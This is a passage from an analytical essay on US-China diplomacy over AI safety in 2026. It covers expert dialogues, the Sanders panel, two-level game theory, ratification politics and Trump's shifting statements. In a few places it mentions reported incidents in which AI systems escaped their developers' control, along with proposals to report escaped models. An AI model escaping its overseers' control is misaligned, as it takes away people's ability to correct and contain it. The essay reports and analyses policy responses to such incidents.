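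The accusations probably made Americans less willing to share testing methods or give Chinese researchers access to models. They did not prevent talks on a narrower subject, incident warnings, which give a rival little to copy. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported in September that the two governments had proposed an alert system.

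### Chinese reactions to American restrictions

American restrictions have strengthened the Chinese officials and companies that favour self-reliance. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and Chinese developers immediately offered to take over its customers. In September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its services, wherever they were based. Both bans gave Chinese developers more customers and a better argument for state support.

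DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. On the day of R1's release he attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and a month later one with Xi. These meetings are good evidence that China's leaders were listening to different people, but weak evidence that their goals had changed, since China had adopted an ambitious plan for self-reliance in technology in 2015, long before the chip controls.

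The restrictions have not turned official opinion against talks. Tian reports in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* that in June 2026 the party newspaper *People's Daily* warned of an "AI Iron Curtain" and also called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. The newspaper expresses the party's position, so its article does not show what officials think in private.

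Chinese experts who favour cooperation now attach conditions to it. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises an article by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. Cai supports exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into a system that the United States alone had defined. She also worries that governments will use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers.

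Chinese restrictions provoke Americans in turn. In April 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, argued against listening to Chinese experts on AI policy, citing the fact that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had moved to Singapore (Fox News, 2026). Hawks in each country can thus cite the other's restrictions to justify more of their own.

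### Expert meetings

Scientists and former officials have met far more regularly than the two governments. China Focus counts five sessions of the International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023, in addition to the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) records the results of a separate dialogue on the digital economy. Senator Bernie Sanders held the most public of these meetings at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026.

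| Channel | Who took part | What they asked for | What governments did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao | Five "red lines" (Beijing, March 2024), among them no self-replicating AI | No joint official text adopts the red lines |
| Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue | Former officials and scholars | Shared definitions and ways to avoid an unintended conflict | Agreed in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons, but did not adopt the definitions |
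| Digital economy dialogue, October 2025 | Former officials, academics and people from industry | Recommendations to both governments, after discussing more official contact | Agreed on an AI dialogue seven months later |
| Sanders event, April 2026 | Two scientists based in North America and two in China | Joint safety standards and no uncontrolled superintelligence | Agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but no ban |

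An official step that follows a meeting may have had other causes. The clearest sign of expert work entering a policy debate comes from China. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay on relations with Washington. According to AI Safety in China, the essay cited the *International AI Safety Report*, written by experts from many countries, to argue that managing AI's risks had become a global issue. The citation shows that the report reached Chinese analysts, but they may have used it to support a view they already held. The essay also cited Mythos, which would have alarmed them even without any expert dialogue.

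The route is less visible in Washington. A former senior American official who took part in such meetings told DefenseScoop (2024) that participants can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues still in government. R. David Edelman, a member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments can explore ideas this way with "total deniability" about the results. This deniability also makes influence very hard to prove.

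The official talks of May 2024 count against the dialogue's influence. Ryan Hass, who leads the Brookings side, calls them "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different ideas of the agenda. The unofficial dialogue had been running for more than four years by then, and if it had been preparing officials well, they should at least have known what the other side wanted to discuss. China Focus offers a reason for the American part of the failure: the researchers who attend such dialogues and the experts who brief Congress on AI strategy work largely apart.

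### The Sanders event

Sanders's guests were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that the two Chinese scientists joined online. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, so few of the people whose votes a treaty would need were present.

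Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains a transcript of the researchers' remarks. Xue proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could develop safety standards and technical protocols despite their rivalry. Zeng said that nobody yet knew how to keep superintelligence safe and that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. He wanted governments to move from statements of agreement to measures they could carry out.

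Two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to open an official AI dialogue. The event almost certainly did not cause the agreement. Sanders told the audience he had been "surprised and delighted" to learn that AI safety was apparently already on the summit's agenda. Bessent's stated purpose, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, also had more to do with Mythos than with the panel's fears about superintelligence.

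On 11 May Sanders asked the two presidents to let scientists share technical information and draft red lines, to ensure models are safe, and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*). The September understandings included an exchange about risks but no red lines or treaty.

In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would ban superintelligence and direct the United States to seek international agreements against it. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justifies the bill mainly by the summer's incidents, in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, and does not mention the April panel. Neither house seems to have voted on the bill. Sanders already wanted to slow AI development before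 he met the scientists, so the panel gave them a hearing but did not change his position.

### Does contact with China discredit its supporters?

The backlash began before the event. Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" and wrote that the real threat was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but objected to discussing them with partners from an adversary. Sobolik objected more to the source than to the message, as Putnam's theory predicts.

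The suspicion has some basis, since Xue's national committee on AI governance has the science ministry's support and Zeng also has ties to it. They could not freely criticise their government's policy in public. But an adviser to the Chinese government is a more useful contact than an independent scholar whom no official listens to. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) quotes Sanders's reply to his critics that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could too.

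On 10 June Senator Tom Cotton cited the event when he asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on the debate over data centres. He called two of the four panellists "Chinese government affiliates" (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). In July six House Republicans went further and asked whether any groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). The law requires registration only if a group acts at the request or under the direction of a foreign principal. Wanting the same policy as Beijing is not enough, but an investigation could still frighten donors.

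OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes covert accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for high electricity prices. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had an interest in publicising this, but it found no evidence that the posts spread beyond the operation itself. House Republicans had cited other reports of foreign influence a week earlier. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) notes that those reports did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Trump said he was "not worried" about it.

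The accusations do not seem to have hurt the campaign against data centres in November's local ballots, where voters were thinking about their own costs. A senator defending a treaty with China would be more vulnerable to them, because cooperation with China would be the treaty's purpose. The objection is therefore strong against a campaign that Chinese guests appear to lead, but weaker against a proposal that Americans can defend without them.

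Former American officials argued in July that AI talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This is a safer way to defend contact, because a hawk can accept it without trusting Beijing. But it could cause trouble in Beijing, where security officials may read it as an admission that the talks are a form of spying.

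### Helping the other side win consent

James Sebenius (2012), in *Level II Negotiations*, recommends that negotiators help the other side with its "behind the table" challenges, meaning the work of winning consent at home. Negotiators usually leave the other government to deal with its own domestic opponents.

In July 1990, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was deciding whether to accept a united Germany in NATO while facing hardliners at a Communist Party congress. During the congress, NATO leaders declared that they no longer regarded the Warsaw Pact countries as adversaries and invited him to address the alliance. This let Gorbachev tell the hardliners that NATO had changed, and he accepted German membership days later. West Germany was also offering large sums of money, so the declaration's separate effect is uncertain.

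The same advice would change how American officials talk about AI. Bessent explained the talks by saying that "the Chinese are substantially behind us," as quoted by Geopolitechs. That reassures American hawks but embarrasses any Chinese official who has to defend the dialogue. Bessent could instead say that both countries face the same danger from criminals, which is true and would do him little political harm at home. He could also offer what Cai asked for, such as identical reporting duties for both sides. China's negotiators could then present the agreement as one between equals.

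Beijing could help American supporters more through actions than praise, which would be a burden to them. It might punish a Chinese company for opening fraudulent accounts with an American developer, or send the first useful warning through the incident channel. Like side payments, such gestures work best on undecided people. Sanders is already convinced and Cotton may be impossible to persuade, but a senator like Jim Banks, who accepts talks but expects China to cheat, might take notice of a warning that American engineers had confirmed.

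## Heads of government as promoters and blockers of AI agreements

A warning from Beijing might win over Senator Banks, but the Senate can vote only on a treaty that the president chooses to send it. Putnam points out that the chief negotiator can normally veto a deal, even when people at home want it more than the negotiator does. In early 1987, for example, European publics were more willing than their governments to accept a Soviet proposal to remove two classes of nuclear missile from Europe.

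A leader's veto weakens if the leader could lose office for rejecting a popular deal and the other side knows it. Putnam thinks American discontent over the Vietnam War affected the terms that President Nixon accepted in Paris. Trump is under much less pressure on AI, because he cannot run again and no poll has yet shown public demand for a treaty on frontier models.

### What leaders want from an agreement

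One of the three motives Putnam lists for leaders is better standing at home, either from the agreement itself or from its results. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Trump urged Xi to produce more refined petroleum. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) noted that high energy prices could affect the midterm elections. An AI incident channel does not give voters a benefit as tangible as cheaper fuel.

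Leaders also use foreign talks to win support at home for a policy they already favour. Italian conservatives did this in 1974 and 1977, when pressure from the International Monetary Fund helped them pass measures they could not have passed alone. A president who wanted compulsory testing of AI models could likewise tell Congress that China would test its models only if America did.

Finally, leaders act on their own view of the national interest. Putnam thinks this motive best explains why Carter worked so hard for the Panama Canal treaties. If a leader's motives conflict, Putnam expects standing at home to come first.

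Leaders have also built coalitions of supporters, so they may refuse a deal that could pass only with a different coalition. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) lists what draws Trump to AI, including a race that America is winning, new data centres, a booming stock market and technology executives competing for his attention. A mutual slowdown would threaten all of these, but a duty to report accidents would not threaten any of them unless the reports made the news.

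### Can hawks make peace more easily?

Nixon built his career on anti-communism, and his visit to Beijing in 1972 produced the saying that it takes a Nixon to go to China. Voters and legislators trust a hawk not to give too much away. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) argues that a dove can also get an arms agreement through the Senate but has to make extra concessions to win the votes, which are the premium of the title.

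In their model, the president and an expert senator know whether the rival country will keep a treaty, but the senator whose vote decides the outcome does not. All three weigh military strength against everything else the country could buy. If the country spends a share m of its resources on arms and its rival spends a share r, an actor's satisfaction is (1 − m) + g × m/(m + r), where a higher g means a more hawkish actor.

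Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States spends 20 percent and its rival 16 percent. A hawk whose g is 1 would like to spend 24 percent. A dove whose g is 0.64 would like to spend only 16 percent, and would welcome a cut even if the rival made none. The deciding senator therefore learns little from a dove's signature about whether the treaty is safe, but a lot from a hawk's, because a hawk would not cut unless the rival was going to comply.

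A dovish president needs the endorsement of a defence expert in Congress, but these experts tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. The president can propose smaller arms cuts, risk defeat, or win the endorsement with a concession, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover. In the model, an endorsement won this way is still informative, because the expert would demand a larger concession to endorse a treaty that the rival was going to break, and the other senators can see what the president conceded.

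| Agreement | President | What the president gave for support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I agreements, 1972 | Nixon | A submarine and a bomber that the administration already wanted | 88 to 2 in the Senate |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | A rise of about 4 percent in defence spending, after he had asked for 3 | No vote; Carter gave up after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Almost nothing | Unanimous consent |
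| New START, 2010 | Obama | About $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | 71 to 26 |

Carter wanted Sam Nunn, a Democrat whose judgment on defence other senators followed, to endorse SALT II. Nunn asked for annual increases of 4 to 5 percent in defence spending, and Carter had nearly met this demand when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. Obama's officials contacted Jon Kyl, who had organised the votes against the nuclear test ban in 1999, at least thirty times about New START, but he refused to support it. Bob Corker, another Republican, then endorsed the treaty, and Obama kept his promise to fund nuclear modernisation.

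Four cases are too few to prove the argument, and the presidents differed in more than hawkishness. Soviet and Russian actions made the two Democrats' search for votes harder. An alarm over a Soviet brigade in Cuba interrupted Carter's in August 1979, and Russia had invaded Georgia two years before Obama's. Party mattered too, because Democratic senators usually favor arms control. A Republican president therefore starts with most of their votes, while a Democratic president needs votes from Republicans who may simply want to deny him a victory. Kreps and colleagues concede that such partisanship is hard to distinguish from real hawkishness.

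#### A president who is tough on China

Applying the model means asking whether a president would sign an agreement even if China were going to cheat. Few senators would suspect Trump of wanting to slow American AI for its own sake. If he signed a mutual limit on development, senators would have good reason to think he considered it safe, and he would probably have to make few concessions to win their support. But in the model, some presidents are too hawkish to accept any terms the other country would offer. Trump may be one of them on AI, in which case his credibility with hawks would not help secure an agreement.

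On chips, a senator could reasonably have the opposite suspicion, that Trump would release them whether or not China kept a safety promise. According to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), a House committee found that the Commerce Department had approved the transfer of 879,868 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties by May 2026. Not all of the approvals led to sales, but the Pentagon had linked some of the buyers to China's military. Because of this suspicion, Trump would need an endorser such as Banks or Cotton to trade chips for safety. The obvious thing for them to demand in return is the chip legislation they already support, which would ban the sale of the best chips he had to offer.

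A Democratic successor would probably have to concede more than Trump to win domestic support for a limit on development. The concession would likely be more funding for military AI, so the two countries would restrain themselves less than the treaty's main terms implied. The concessions could also be harder to settle than in arms control, where few interest groups lobby, because AI companies lobby constantly and can tell Congress things the president would rather explain himself.

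### Creating an opening or announcing a result

Some leaders enable negotiations that their officials could not have started. Others announce terms that officials have already settled, and another leader could probably have done the same. Telling the two apart requires asking what would have happened without the leader.

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, created an opportunity for international agreement on AI by convening the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and inviting China over objections from within his own party. His government also founded a state institute to test frontier models and commissioned the first international scientific report on AI safety. He lost office in July 2024, but the institute and the report continued. The G7 countries had begun their own talks on AI months before Bletchley, so governments would probably have agreed on some text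 without him, but it is less likely that China would have taken part.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, French president Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private or foreign money, and gave safety less prominence than Sunak had. He could not persuade the United States or Britain to sign the final declaration. Indian prime minister Narendra Modi won wider support in New Delhi a year later, when more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. It contained no binding commitments, which helps explain why so many countries joined. At the same summit, the American delegation rejected global governance of AI. Modi's main contribution was to give developing countries a larger part in the discussion.

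Xi's clearest achievement is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which he launched in July 2026, a year after his premier proposed it. Because it has a treaty and a headquarters, it should be harder to abandon than a summit declaration, but it has not yet restrained any AI laboratory.

Trump reopened a channel to China that had lapsed under both his own administration and Biden's. Bessent did much of the work and, Berkowitz reported, concentrated on the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the Washington summit. The presidents then approved it. Bessent could not have offered the channel without Trump's permission, but nothing suggests that Trump shaped its terms. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups for keeping disputes from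 escalating.

### Trump on AI, September to November 2026

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump said the fear that AI would seize control of the world, wipe out humanity, and "all other things bad" was a "HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes his claim that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang during Huang's on-stage interview and assured the audience that robots would not take over.

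Less than two weeks later, the White House announced the AI dialogue with China and the channel for reporting incidents.

On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, and Ruberry (*Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026) also names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as one of its heads. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), but he did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

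In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told other leaders that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. But he opposed global rules that could control or stifle it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On the same visit, he reached the understanding on military AI that Bessent described the next day. EconoTimes notes that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence".

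### Bessent and Lutnick

Bessent negotiates with China, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick controls the chip exports that China might want in return. The two men have been rivals since late 2024, when both wanted to be Treasury secretary.

In autumn 2026 Bessent and Lutnick fell out over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and that American officials suspected of diverting chips to China. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, report that on 5 November Bessent asked why the company was not on the Commerce Department's blacklist, and that Lutnick promised to look into it. Curi and Caputo's sources said Lutnick had resisted for a year because he feared escalating the trade war. The department denied that the conversation took place. It had not added any company to the list for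 more than a year.

Bessent made the quarrel public on 13 November, when he told CNBC that the Treasury and three other agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". *Trump's inner circle throws Howard Lutnick under the bus* (Mollman, 2026) cites a Reuters report that White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out. Yet Lutnick was due to travel to China with Trump the following week. Commerce restricted remote access to chips on 16 November, and by 20 November Bessent was playing down his differences with Lutnick.

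Bessent was only partly hawkish. He wanted stricter enforcement of the existing chip rules but opposed the chip bills in Congress. "We just need them enforced," he said of the rules (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Bessent on AI chip curbs*). Those rules let the administration tighten or relax controls during a negotiation, a freedom that a statute would remove.

Their dispute also shows how little a negotiator can promise about another department's work. Even Trump's instruction was unclear. On 13 November Bessent said that the president had ruled out selling China any Nvidia chip above the H100 (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). A week later he said that China could buy the H200, the H100's more powerful successor, under licence (AsiaOne), so Chinese officials who wanted to know the American limit on chips would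 have had to ask Trump.

### Flexible, inconsistent or narrow?

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue, four months before the "hoax" posts, so the dialogue cannot be the result of a later change of mind. This timing is evidence against the explanation that Trump changed his mind as he learned more, although some of his later actions fit it. He created the task force just after meeting the companies' leaders, and by November he was acknowledging harms that he had dismissed in September.

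The argument that the president is inconsistent rests mostly on his words. Taken literally, "all other things bad" covers the incidents the new channel is meant to report. The task force without stated powers and the conflicting chip limits also suggest that he announces things before deciding what they mean.

Trump's actions have been steadier. He has accepted arrangements with China that leave him in charge and impose no lasting rules on American companies, and he has refused global arrangements. Werbach (2025) anticipated much of this position in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. He wrote in November 2025 that the administration aggressively dismissed global governance of AI, but that cooperation on the safety of frontier models remained possible, much as it had been for Washington and Moscow on preventing accidental nuclear war. The order that forced Anthropic to withdraw two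 models in June also fits this position, because it was a decision by Trump's own administration and not a standing rule. In September Trump boasted of having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

A narrow but stable position is therefore the best of the three explanations, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because Trump has committed to so little that a president with almost any opinion of AI could have done the same. A proposal that both countries require their developers to report escaped models within three days would be a better test. If Trump refused it but kept the incident channel open, that would fit a narrow position, whereas accepting it would show that he is more flexible than his record suggests.
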